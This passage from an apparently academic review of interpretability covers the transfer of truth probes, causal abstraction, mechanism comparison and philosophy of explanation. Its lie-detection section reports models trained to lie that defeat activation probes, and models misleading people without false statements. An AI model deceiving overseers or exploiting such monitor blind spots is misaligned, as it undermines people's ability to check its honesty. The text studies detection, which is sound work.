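In the last column, the probes trained on the test task do much better, so probes can often detect truth even where transfer fails. Researchers disagree about whether one direction could work for every task. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* that it couldn't. They trained probes to predict whether a model's own answer was correct, using seven datasets and three models. The probes transferred among general-knowledge questions, but not to biology or mathematics. Probes trained on six datasets still performed substantially worse on the seventh.

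Ying and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion because a single probe trained on all their domains did about as well on each as the best specialised probe. But their training data included every domain they tested, whereas Azizian's team excluded the test domain from training. The two results are compatible, because a direction that works across many known domains can exist even if nobody can find it without examples from each. A 2024 study by Liu and colleagues, which Ying's team cites, is more encouraging because probes trained on more than 40 datasets worked well on other tasks.

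The word "orthogonal" also overstates how different the probes are. An ordinary cosine counts every dimension equally, although activations hardly vary along most of them. Ying and colleagues weight the dimensions by the covariance $\Sigma$ of the test data:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top\Sigma\,w_B}} .$$

The probes (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, so their ordinary cosine is 0. But if the data has a variance of 9 along the first axis and 1 along the second, the cosine weighted by variance is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8, and the probes will rank most statements similarly. Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variance in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. However, it can't predict transfer to a new domain, because calculating it requires a probe trained there.

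### Instructions, personas and trained liars

Changing the prompt can change the truth direction even when the statement stays the same. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements, the new truth directions were almost perpendicular to those they had found without a question. Different wordings of the question gave closely aligned directions. Poulis and colleagues also cite work by Schouten and colleagues in which adding a premise before a statement shifted the probe's output. A probe used on a long document or conversation would have to handle far more context than one extra sentence.

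Bürger's team gave LLaMA3-8B role-play scenarios, such as an estate agent selling a house with termites, and their classifier told lies from honest replies with 93.8% accuracy on 104 clear cases. This is encouraging, but the model lied mostly in scenarios that gave it a reason to, so a classifier could score well by detecting the reason rather than the lie. On honest replies in those scenarios, the classifier's accuracy was 82%, though there were only six such replies.

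*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026), a later study that Bürger co-wrote, removes this shortcut. It uses 8,916 responses from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Of the eight published probes it tested, many failed, particularly when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same character.

Ying's team held the prompt fixed in a similar way, telling the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. They counted true statements as lies, because the user expects false ones. A probe for literal truth should therefore score near 0, and a probe for meeting the user's expectations near 1. The probes scored about 0.55, so they weren't reliably tracking either one.

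In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested four lie detectors on 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. When prompts induced the lying, all four detectors did better on more capable models. The activation probes and a detector that used output probabilities did much worse on 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they believed. A detector that read the models' written reasoning kept a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on these models, partly because Cooney had verified their beliefs from that same reasoning.

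Further training can also make probes transfer less well. In the base version of Llama-70B, before its training as a chat assistant, probes for ordinary truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies, compared with 0.62 in the chat version. No truth probe can detect deception that involves no false statements, and Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models can reliably mislead people this way.

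### Three claims about other models

"Truth directions are universal" could mean at least three things, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | What would support it |
| --- | --- |
| The method works in many models | A new probe trained in each model is accurate on unseen statements |
| Each model has a direction for truth | The probe stays accurate when truth is separated from its usual correlates, and shifting activations along it changes the model's answers |
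| One model's direction maps into another | The mapped direction works in the second model, and random directions don't |

There is good evidence that the method works in many models, at least for simple factual statements. Bürger's team repeated it in six models and Poulis's team in four, training new probes for each model. Auditors also use a separate probe for each model, as in the lie-detection audit of four models described in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026).

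The evidence that each model has a direction for truth is more mixed. Marks and Tegmark's interventions support this claim for two sizes of LLaMA-2, but Bürger's team didn't intervene on any of their six models. Ying and colleagues intervened on Llama-8B by adding directions while it answered factual questions. Directions specific to one domain raised the odds of the right answer over a wrong one by about 5% on average, but the general direction lowered them by about 7%. Ying and colleagues suggest that a general direction may be good for monitoring but not for steering. Their results needn't contradict the much larger effects in LLaMA-2, which was judging statements already in the prompt rather than producing answers.

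Ying's team also found that accurate directions for single domains remained after they removed the general directions. That model has several truth directions of varying breadth, so "the truth direction" is probably the wrong description for it.

Separately trained models may each develop a direction for truth because it helps them predict text. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on text in which true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false with false, so recognising that a text has been false so far helps to predict what comes next. The model first memorised individual facts and only later learned to separate true from false along a line. If large models learn the distinction for the same reason, it may be closer to "this text is reliable" than to "this is true". That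 would fit the trouble that probes have with personas.

Whether one model's direction can be mapped into another is a separate question, and finding a direction independently in each of six models doesn't answer it. Because models use different coordinates, researchers have to translate a direction before they can use it in another model. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) connects two models by running both on the same neutral text and fitting

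$$h_B \approx M h_A + b .$$

If the map $x \mapsto Mx + b$ takes model A's vectors to model B's, then adding a direction $\delta$ to model A's vector changes the mapped vector by $M\delta$, because $b$ cancels. The corresponding direction in model B is therefore $M\delta$. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) uses maps of this kind to steer larger models with directions from smaller ones.

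A mapped direction can change model B's behaviour without representing truth, because pushing activations in almost any direction can change behaviour. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026) cites a study by Syed that mapped a direction for misaligned behaviour across four model families. The mapped direction changed the models' behaviour, but random directions changed it about as much. A convincing test for truth would need to compare the mapped direction with random ones and include negated statements, on which a direction for plausible text would fail.

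For simple facts, mapping a direction from one model to another may not be worth the trouble, since anyone can run the same labelled city sentences through a new open model and train a new probe. Mapping would help more with directions that take more work to find, such as one from models that Cooney had to train to lie and then check for hidden beliefs.

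## How to tell whether two networks share a mechanism

Researchers have so far meant different things by "the same mechanism". Trott compared what heads attend to and when they form, Xu compared which ablations did the most damage, and Lan and colleagues compared which features are active on the same text. Two networks can match in one respect and differ in the others. A stricter approach is to write down an algorithm and test whether it describes what happens inside both networks.

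### Testing an algorithm against a network

Geiger and colleagues call the relation between a network and an algorithm that correctly describes it causal abstraction. The algorithm consists of a few variables, each calculated from earlier ones. A mapping assigns a group of neurons to each variable and specifies which activations stand for which value. It can leave some neurons out. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if interventions have matching effects on the two:

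$$\tau(\text{network after } I) = \text{algorithm after } \omega(I).$$

Here $I$ is an intervention on the network, $\omega(I)$ is the corresponding change to the algorithm, and $\tau$ maps the network's activations to values of the algorithm's variables.

One of their examples is a tiny network that takes two positive numbers and outputs the larger one:

$$y_1=\max(0,x_1-x_2),\quad y_2=\max(0,x_2-x_1),\quad y_3=x_1+x_2,\quad z=\tfrac12(y_1+y_2+y_3).$$

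For the inputs 5 and 3, the middle values are 2, 0 and 8, and the output is 5. At least two algorithms would give the same outputs. One compares the two numbers and returns the larger, and the other adds half their difference to half their sum.

An interchange intervention can tell these algorithms apart. With 5 and 3 as the base input and 2 and 7 as the source, the intervention sets $y_1$ and $y_2$ to their source values, 0 and 5, and the output becomes (0 + 5 + 8)/2 = 6.5. If those two neurons recorded only which number is larger, the network would now output the second base number, 3. If they recorded the difference, it would add half of 5 to half of 8 and output 6.5, as it does. Geiger and colleagues offer the comparison algorithm as an abstraction of this network, but although that algorithm gives the right output on every ordinary run, it predicts the wrong output after this swap.

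Nobody can try every intervention on a large network, so researchers usually sample some and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. If one algorithm scores highly in both networks, that is evidence that they share a mechanism, but the evidence is weaker if many other algorithms would have scored just as highly.

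### Many explanations for one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations that fit one small network trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates. For example, a network could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or it could check separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first". The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, which was small enough for the researchers to test candidate explanations exhaustively.

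They searched in two ways. Starting from circuits, they found 85 parts of the network that compute XOR perfectly on their own. They then listed every way to label each circuit's neurons as logic gates that was consistent with the neurons' activations, which gave 45,543 labellings, or 535.8 per circuit on average. Starting from two candidate algorithms, they looked for groups of neurons on which every interchange intervention succeeded. They found 159 such mappings, including perfect ones for both algorithms.

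As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

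XOR is an extreme case because it has only four distinct inputs, apart from a little added noise, which leaves little data for ruling out explanations. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. This suggests that richer data doesn't remove the problem. However, those layers had at most three neurons each, and the result can't show how many explanations would fit a language model.

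Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either. Several explanations can be equally simple, and when two describe quite different algorithms, one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject one of them. Méloux and colleagues consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. If someone only wants to predict or control a network, any explanation that lets them do this well is good enough. Similarly, physicists get the same predictions from Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics and use whichever is convenient.

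The uniqueness of an explanation matters more when researchers compare networks. If one team shows that one XOR algorithm fits network A, and another team shows that a different one fits network B, they might report two mechanisms even though both algorithms fit both networks equally well. The disagreement over how networks combine elements of $S_5$ arose partly in this way, with two teams describing the same sort of network differently. A fair comparison tests both networks against the same list of candidate algorithms, including some that the researchers expect to fail.

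### Mappings that can fit anything

Causal abstraction doesn't limit how complicated the mapping between an explanation's variables and a network's activations can be. In early work, researchers matched each variable to particular neurons. They now usually rotate a layer's activations first, so that a variable can correspond to any direction. But some features may not correspond to directions, which is a reason to allow more flexible mappings.

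Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves the task, if there is no limit on the mapping between them. The proof also makes a few assumptions that are plausible for language models. The most important is that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer. Another is that, for each possible output, every layer has some pattern of activations that produces it.

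Under these assumptions, the mapping can work like a lookup table, identifying the input from the activations and looking up the value the algorithm's variable should have. After a swap, it picks activations that make the later layers produce the answer the algorithm predicts. The algorithm then passes every test, but only because the mapping contains the solution.

Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice on the indirect-object task, using Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB ("Mary and John … Mary gave") or ABBA ("Mary and John … John gave"). They trained a nonlinear mapping, a small neural network, to make swaps of this variable succeed. The mapping reached 100% accuracy in untrained models with random weights, so by this test a trained model would share a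 mechanism with its random starting point.

Rotations were much more discriminating. In the 410-million-parameter model, their accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance during training and came close to perfect only at the end. Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify preferring rotations, even though these results make them look like the better choice. Even rotations sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may have learned part of the task too.

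The choice of mapping also affects where a variable appears to be in a network. In another experiment, a three-layer network received four items and computed whether the first two matched if and only if the last two did. The results of these two comparisons seemed to become much harder to find in the third layer when the researchers used rotations, but they could find them in every layer with nonlinear mappings. Someone who uses a different mapping for each of two networks could therefore conclude that a variable is at different depths when only the method differs.

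Causal abstraction can still be useful despite these results, because the proof shows only that a suitable mapping exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues tested the indirect-object mapping on names absent from its training data, its accuracy was low, as one would expect from something like a lookup table. Testing on new inputs is therefore a good check. To compare two networks, researchers should also use the same type and size of mapping in both and repeat the test on untrained copies. If the untrained copies score as highly as the trained networks, the score isn't evidence of what the networks have learned.

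### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a way to compare two models without first working out what algorithm either one uses. In the paper, a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm correctly describes it, and two algorithms are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. This definition avoids relying on a single explanation per network, which the XOR results showed to be risky.

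Nobody can list every implementation, so their method, Congruity, uses samples.

1. Draw two versions of one model, A and A′, by altering components that don't affect its behaviour on the task. Draw B and B′ from the other model in the same way.
2. Run them on the same inputs and record their hidden activations.
3. Measure the distance between two versions by how badly a linear function predicts each one's activations from the other's.
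4. Add a point if A is at least as close to A′ as it is to B. Add another if B is at least as close to B′ as it is to A.
5. Repeat this $n$ times with new versions, and call the total number of points $s$.

The score is

$$\text{congruity} = 1-\left|\frac{s}{n}-1\right|.$$

If the models work differently, each version should always be closest to the other version of the same model. Every comparison then earns a point, so $s = 2n$ and the score is 0. If the models share an algorithm, B should be as close to A as A′ is, so each comparison should earn a point about half the time. The total is then about $n$ and the score about 1. In ten rounds, 9 points from A's comparisons and 8 from B's would give a score of 1 − |1.7 − 1| = 0.3, while 5 and 6 would give 0.9.

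However, adding the points can hide a difference. If A gets 10 points and B gets none, the score is a perfect 1, even though A is always closer to its own variant. This could happen if B's versions vary so widely that they are further from each other than from A. Reporting the two totals separately would reveal this.

To check the method, Sun and Toneva needed models whose algorithms they already knew. They wrote six algorithms for judging whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first. One of these then checks that the gaps between neighbours are all equal, and another checks that odd and even numbers alternate. The two that don't sort the list look for duplicates.

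The researchers turned each of six algorithms into a transformer and trained 100 variants of it, with two to six layers and two to eight heads per layer. The training kept each variant's internal workings in line with the original algorithm. All 600 models were at least 96% accurate, so their accuracy gave little indication of which algorithm they used. Congruity was high between models with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between a sorting algorithm and a non-sorting one. An intermediate value makes sense for different sorting algorithms because they share their first step.

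Sun and Toneva then applied Congruity to GPT-2 and Pythia models on the indirect-object task. They made ten versions of each model and ran them on 200 sentences. Average congruity was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between families. This agrees with their reading of earlier circuit studies, in which each family consistently uses its own circuit. They conclude that interpreting the 160-million-parameter Pythia model is enough to understand how the 2.8-billion-parameter one does this task. The pattern had unexplained exceptions, such as a raised score between Pythia-160M and GPT-2 medium.

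Sun and Toneva made their versions by altering attention heads outside circuits that other researchers had already found, so this experiment relied on much of the work that Congruity is meant to save. They reasonably reply that the method needs only a list of unimportant components, which is far easier to produce than a minimal circuit. But if the list mistakenly includes a head that matters, versions of the same model will differ more from each other. The other model will then look closer by comparison, and two quite different models can get a higher score.

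It is also unclear how much of the low score between families comes from the indirect-object mechanism. GPT-2 and Pythia differ in training text and several design choices, which could make their activations less alike on any task. Sun and Toneva also compared GPT-2 with itself on two tasks, predicting the next token of ordinary text and naming a word's part of speech, and found a congruity of 0.48. This gives some reason for concern, because one model doing different tasks scored higher than two families doing the same task, though the comparison is rough since the experiments weren't set up identically. A better test would use language models from one family that are known to solve a task in different ways.

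Under any test, two networks share a mechanism only at some level of detail. The clock and pizza algorithms, for instance, both place the numbers on circles and combine them, so they match at that level, but they differ in how they combine them. Sun and Toneva prove that if researchers may choose any level, every pair of models with the same outputs has an interpretation in common, because a one-step algorithm that turns each input straight into its output describes both. In Congruity, the level depends on which components the researcher alters, so a score means little without that information.

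### How many interventions a claim needs

All of these methods rely on a limited number of interventions. He and colleagues, who compared the reseeded GPT-2 models, also worked out what such experiments can establish. They say that an experiment certifies a claim if the chance of wrongly asserting it is at most $\alpha$, whatever the true mechanism is. Whether this is possible depends on how easily the experiment can distinguish the actual mechanism from the nearest one that would make the claim false:

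$$D^* = \max_w\,\inf_{\theta'}\,\sum_a w_a\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(P^a_\theta\,\|\,P^a_{\theta'}\right).$$

Here $\theta$ is the actual mechanism, $\theta'$ ranges over the mechanisms that falsify the claim, and $P^a_\theta$ gives the probabilities of the possible outcomes of experiment $a$. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure that Fehlauer and colleagues used to compare predictions. The weights $w_a$ are the shares of trials spent on each experiment, chosen to make the mechanisms as easy to distinguish as possible. He and colleagues call $D^*$ the information distance. If it is zero, no amount of data can certify the claim. If it is positive, certification takes on average at least

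$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

trials.

Suppose the claim is that swapping a certain pair of heads changes the model's answer more than 90% of the time, and the true rate is 95%. The nearest mechanism that falsifies the claim has a rate of 90%, so the distance is

$$D^* = 0.95\ln\frac{0.95}{0.90}+0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.10}\approx 0.0167.$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, $\ln(1/\alpha)$ is about 3.00, so certification needs at least 3.00/0.0167, or about 180 swaps. If the true rate were 91%, the distance would fall to about 0.00057 and the minimum would rise to about 5,200. The gap between the true rate and the threshold would be a fifth as large, but certification would need almost 30 times as many swaps. In GPT-2 small, where the best three heads succeed 90.5% of the time, the minimum would be around 20,000.

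Researchers who only estimate the success rate on a batch of prompts can easily get such close cases wrong. When He and colleagues set the threshold half a percentage point above the true success rate, making the claim false, estimates from 100 prompts still supported it 38% of the time, and estimates from 2,000 prompts did so 16% of the time. Their own procedure never asserted a false claim of this kind in 3,600 attempts on language models.

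More data can't distinguish two networks if the experiment records only behaviour they share. He and colleagues built two small networks, one with feedback loops and one without, that respond to inputs with identical probabilities at a chosen delay. The information distance between the networks is zero for an experiment that records only those responses. If the experiment also records one internal unit, about 17 trials are enough to favour the right network by 20 to 1.

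They also trained 30 recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and carry information forward in hidden units. Each had six hidden units and was trained to track whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. All 30 were 100% accurate. After a network had read three digits, the researchers changed some of its hidden units to the values they took after a different three digits, then gave the network three more. They tried this with every set of hidden units and all 512 combinations of digits. They found the smallest set that, more than 90% of the time, made the network answer as if it had started with the other three digits. This set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

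The networks therefore differ in how many units they need to store the answer so far. But in each network some set of units stores it, so all 30 fit an algorithm that remembers "odd" or "even" and updates it with each new digit. Different circuit sizes are evidence that networks store a variable differently, not that they use different algorithms. Circuit size can also change during training while accuracy barely changes, as it did in the Stanford model from seed 21.

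Showing that two circuit sizes differ takes more work than finding a circuit in each network. If one network needs two heads and another needs three, a single successful pair shows that two are enough in the first, but the researcher has to show that every pair fails in the second. In instruction-tuned language models, He and colleagues needed about a thousand interventions to rule out all single heads and 100,000 to 300,000 to rule out all pairs.

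Their theory also implies that some claims of sameness are impossible to certify. One example is the claim that two networks have exactly equal success rates. Any difference would make the claim false, and the difference could be arbitrarily small, so the information distance is zero. A researcher can only certify that the rates differ by less than a stated amount. Circuit sizes are whole numbers, so a claim that two networks both need exactly two heads doesn't have this problem, unless a success rate is exactly at the threshold.

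### Which test suits which claim

None of these tests can replace the others. The theory by He and colleagues shows how much data a claim needs, but not whether the mapping behind it is too flexible. Congruity can suggest that two models share an algorithm without identifying the algorithm.

| Claim about two networks | Suitable test | Main safeguard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both use a particular algorithm | Interchange interventions with the same type of mapping in both | New inputs, rival algorithms and untrained copies |
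| Both use the same algorithm, whatever it is | Congruity | Both totals reported, and models with known algorithms as a check |
| A variable takes the same number of components in both | A search for the smallest sufficient set in each | Proof that smaller sets fail, at a stated threshold |
| Matched components do the same job | Ablating or swapping the match in each network on the same inputs | Random components as a control |

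The evidence a researcher needs depends on what they want to carry over from one network to the other. Someone who plans to disable a behaviour in a second network by removing a matched component needs evidence that removing it has the same effect in both networks. A shared algorithm wouldn't be enough, because the second network might have a backup for that component. Someone who wants to know whether the second network will make the same kind of mistake on unfamiliar inputs has more use for evidence that the networks share an algorithm, even if its parts are in different places.

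## Invariance, stability and breadth in causal explanation

An explanation can reach beyond the case it came from in more than one way. Philosophers of science worked out the differences using much simpler examples than neural networks, such as a spring. Hooke's law gives the force with which a stretched spring pulls back:

$$F=-kX,$$

where $X$ is the extension and $k$ the stiffness. A spring with a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre pulls back with 5 newtons when someone stretches it by 5 centimetres, and with 10 newtons at 10 centimetres.

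The law is invariant to the extent that it stays correct when someone changes $X$, the cause it mentions. It holds for moderate stretches but fails once the spring is stretched out of shape. The law is stable to the extent that it stays correct when conditions it doesn't mention change. It still holds if the spring is moved to another room, but not if strong heat softens the metal. Its breadth is the range of objects it applies to, which includes most metal springs but not a rubber band pulled to several times its length. A formula fitted to one odd spring could be correct at every extension and temperature but apply to no other object.

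### Causes as things someone could change

The philosopher James Woodward proposed invariance as a replacement for the older view that every scientific explanation relies on a law of nature. Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, argues that a generalisation can be explanatory even if it has exceptions or holds only within a limited range, as long as it stays true through the right kinds of change. A generalisation either is a law or isn't, but it can be more or less invariant. His account suits neural networks because researchers don't expect to find exceptionless laws about attention heads.

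On Woodward's account, $X$ causes $Y$ if an intervention on $X$ would change $Y$. An intervention has to affect $Y$ only through $X$. Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, illustrate this with a plant whose height depends on water ($X_1$), fertiliser ($X_2$) and unknown factors ($U$):

$$Y=a_1X_1+a_2X_2+U.$$

Watering the plant with a high-pressure hose may damage it, so its poor growth is no evidence against the formula. Ablation can go wrong in the same way, because setting a head's output to zero disturbs later layers as well as removing the information the head carries. Replacing the output with an average, as Wang and colleagues did, therefore comes closer to a proper intervention.

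Sometimes the variable is too coarse. Pouring a season's water on the plant on its last day won't make it tall, even though the total amount of water is the same. Hitchcock and Woodward therefore replace the total with the amount for each week. "Removing the other edges" may be a similarly coarse description of an experiment on a circuit, since Bayat Makou and colleagues got very different results when they set those edges to zero than when they used corrupted values.

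### Depth and other systems

Hitchcock and Woodward argue that one explanation is deeper than another if it covers more possible changes to the same object. In their view, philosophers had looked for the wrong sort of generality, namely how many other objects an explanation fits.

Their main example is Galileo's law of free fall, $h=4.9\,t^2$, with the height $h$ in metres and the time $t$ in seconds. It implies that an object takes one second to fall 4.9 metres. For short drops, Newton's laws give

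$$h=\frac{GM}{2R^2}\,t^2,$$

where $M$ and $R$ are the planet's mass and radius and $G$ is a constant. The Earth's values give back Galileo's 4.9. The values for Mars give about 1.9, so the same drop there takes about 1.6 seconds.

On this view, Newton's version is deeper because it shows how a fall on Earth depends on the Earth's mass and radius, which Galileo's law leaves out. It also fits more planets, but that isn't what makes it deeper.

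The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* argues that the depth of an explanation is separate from the number of systems it covers. Joining Galileo's law of falling bodies to Boyle's law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its volume, produces a statement that covers both kinds of system but explains the pressure of a gas no better than Boyle's law alone. Woodward also considers a neural circuit that occurs in only one kind of animal. He argues that discovering it in other animals would not improve the explanation of how it works in the first. By the same reasoning, finding induction heads in many more transformers doesn't improve the explanation of how GPT-2 continues a repeated phrase.

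That seems right for an explanation of a single network. But comparing networks can add depth if it turns a background condition into a variable. Hitchcock and Woodward's example is the Hardy–Weinberg law, which predicts how common each combination of genes will be from how common each gene was in the previous generation. The law assumes no migration, mutation or natural selection, but population geneticists have more complex equations that include these as variables.

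Zhong and colleagues did something similar with clock and pizza networks. In an explanation of one clock network, the attention rate is a fixed background condition. By training networks at many rates, they showed that this network would probably have used the pizza algorithm if its rate had been close to zero. They therefore identified something that the network's algorithm depended on, which they could not have done by training another fifty clock networks at the same rate.

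Stability under irrelevant changes can't be what makes a generalisation explanatory, because any true generalisation survives countless such changes, including changes in the price of tea in China. Yet a generalisation that breaks down whenever conditions change seems worse than one that doesn't. Hitchcock and Woodward argue that the less stable one breaks down because it omits a variable on which the outcome depends. Greater stability is valuable because it usually means the explanation includes that variable.

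They add that the range of changes mustn't be scattered. Someone could rig Galileo's law with extra terms that cancel out at ten chosen heights. The altered law would be correct at those heights but wrong between them, and they deny that it would explain anything. The nonlinear mappings that Sutter and colleagues trained on the indirect-object task have a similar fault. They worked almost perfectly for names in the training data but poorly for others. To show invariance, researchers also need to test the explanation on similar inputs that they didn't use to build it.

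### Two ways to make a claim more stable

Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2018) point out in *Stability, Breadth and Guidance* that a claim can become more stable in two different ways. They use "background circumstance" to mean anything that the cause and effect variables carry no explicit information about.

Suppose a gene makes people take risks, and Mary, who has it, goes bungee-jumping. "The gene causes bungee-jumping" is true only where people can afford bungee-jumping and live near a place that offers it. "The gene causes risk-taking" is true in those circumstances and many others. Blanchard and colleagues say the second claim has more "breadth", although it holds across more circumstances, not more systems.

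Their other example concerns cholesterol. High cholesterol can cause heart disease, but only when it is the low-density kind. The claim "high low-density cholesterol causes heart disease" therefore doesn't hold in any more circumstances than "high cholesterol causes heart disease", but it is better because it states the condition that the vaguer claim leaves out. They call this virtue "guidance".

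Both kinds of improvement occur in circuit research. For one of the apparent word-sense heads that Rivière and Trott found in Pythia-14M, "this head attends to the previous token" is the broader description, because it also holds in sentences where the adjective isn't right before the noun. The account of the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small needs guidance instead. Adding "when exactly one of the two names is repeated" lets readers know when to rely on the account, although it doesn't make the account work on any more sentences.

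### Unification

Other philosophers think that covering many cases is valuable in itself. On Philip Kitcher's unificationist account, which Hitchcock and Woodward reject as a theory of depth, scientists explain by deriving many different facts from the same few patterns of argument. On this view, Newton's laws explain well because the same reasoning covers tides, planets and falling stones.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, apply this idea to interpretability. They cite induction heads as an example, because a model may use the same heads for many tasks. They also propose a measure of how well an explanation $E$ connects observations $x_1, x_2,\dots$, which they call co-explanation:

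$$\text{CoEx}(E)=\log\frac{P(x_1,x_2,\dots\mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_i\mid E)}.$$

Suppose each of two training runs has an even chance of producing a clock or a pizza, and both produce clocks. If $E$ implies that the runs always match, the probability of two clocks is 1/2. The product of the separate probabilities is 1/4, so the ratio is 2 and the score is one bit. If $E$ implies that the runs are independent, the ratio is 1 and the score is zero.

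This measure doesn't reward combining Galileo's and Boyle's laws, because even when they are combined, a falling stone provides no information about a gas. Oddly, though, a law that every network uses the clock would also score zero, because it makes each result certain without the others. Such a law would score highly on accuracy, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat as a separate virtue, so co-explanation can't be the only measure of generality.

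### Keeping only what makes a difference

Michael Strevens argues for generality in a different way, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. He starts with everything that physically influenced an event, then removes or weakens each detail that isn't needed to guarantee that the event occurs. If a rock breaks a window, its exact weight affects the pattern of the cracks but usually not whether the window breaks, so an explanation of why the window broke should require only that the rock was heavy and fast enough. That explanation covers many other rocks only because the details it omits made no difference to whether this one broke the window.

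Without some limit, this procedure would allow "either a rock or a sonic boom broke the window". Strevens therefore requires the remaining possibilities to be cohesive, meaning roughly that they are close to one another in their underlying physics. Angela Potochnik objects that ecologists use the same equations for very different pairs of predators and prey, even though there is no physical reason to group those pairs together.

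Interpretability researchers face a similar choice. For example, Olsson and colleagues described two ways to build an induction head. A description that allows either one covers more transformers, but it may be two mechanisms joined by an "or". It isn't clear what, in place of physics, would decide whether the two are close enough to count as one.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's measure of how hard an explanation is to vary offers one way to decide. They score an explanation by

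$$hv(E)=\log \text{Acc}(E)-k(E),$$

where $\text{Acc}(E)$ is the probability it gives to the observed data and $k(E)$ is its complexity. If an extra "or" makes the data eight times as probable, it adds three bits to the first term. If it also adds ten bits of complexity, the score falls by seven and the addition isn't worth making. The answer depends on how one measures complexity, though, and they acknowledge that interpretability researchers haven't settled on a measure.

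### Multiple realisation and the cost of abstraction

Philosophers call it multiple realisation when different arrangements of parts produce the same overall behaviour. In a well-known example from neuroscience, *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (Prinz, Bucher and Marder, 2004) simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of a network that generates a rhythm in the stomachs of crustaceans. The versions differed in the strength of their synapses and the properties of their neurons. Widely different versions produced almost indistinguishable rhythms, which suggests that healthy animals could also differ considerably in these respects.

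A description of the rhythm fits all these versions. But two versions with the same rhythm might respond differently if someone weakened the same synapse, and we can't predict how from the rhythm alone. Abstract descriptions of language models also leave out information needed for such predictions. Rivière and Trott looked for the head that attends most from an ambiguous noun to its adjective in a study of nine Pythia-14M runs, which makes it possible to measure how much is lost.

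| Claim about where the head is | Where the claim is true | Heads left to check, out of 24 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Head 1 or 2 of layer 3 | The main model, and other runs only by luck | 2 |
| Layer 3 | About half the runs | 4 |
| Layer 3 or 4 | All nine runs | 8 |
| Somewhere in the model | Any run that has such a head | 24 |

Each claim is true of more runs than the one above it, but it also leaves more work for someone who wants to ablate the head in a new run. That extra work matters only to someone who needs the missing detail. A head's number makes no difference to the model's output, so an explanation of the output doesn't need to include it.

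The same is true outside neuroscience. The philosopher Elliott Sober has argued that the particular carcinogens in smoke explain lung cancer more deeply than smoking does. A reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that any one carcinogen accounts for only some cases, whereas smoking makes a difference to nearly all of them. Smoking is the more useful cause to name in a campaign to prevent the disease, but a chemist trying to remove carcinogens from smoke would need the lower-level explanation.

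Philosophers disagree about whether abstraction can make an explanation deeper as well as more convenient. Weslake (2010), in *Explanatory Depth*, argues that it can, and that explanations outside fundamental physics are sometimes deeper than those within it. On his view, thermodynamics gains depth because it would also apply to systems with different underlying physics, even physically impossible ones. Hitchcock and Woodward's argument implies that this only increases the number of systems the explanation covers.

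Franklin-Hall (2016) argues in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem* that interventionism either gives no reason to prefer a high-level explanation to a low-level one or recommends explanations so abstract that they are nearly empty. Both problems are easy to see in neural networks. With a complete list of GPT-2's weights, one could work out what would happen if any part were different, but few people would call the list the best explanation. "The network computes the right answer" applies to every successful network but doesn't explain how any of them works.

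### One circuit claim assessed in three respects

The indirect-object circuit shows why it helps to assess these kinds of generality separately. One claim about this circuit is that the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small signal which name is repeated, and that this signal determines which name the model gives a higher probability.

The explanation does well under the intervention that researchers have tested most thoroughly. In He and colleagues' swaps, three of these heads were enough to switch the model's preference 90.5% of the time. This is good evidence of invariance over a very small range, because the signal took only two values, one for each name. The experiment can't show what the model would do if the heads signalled a third name or marked both names equally.

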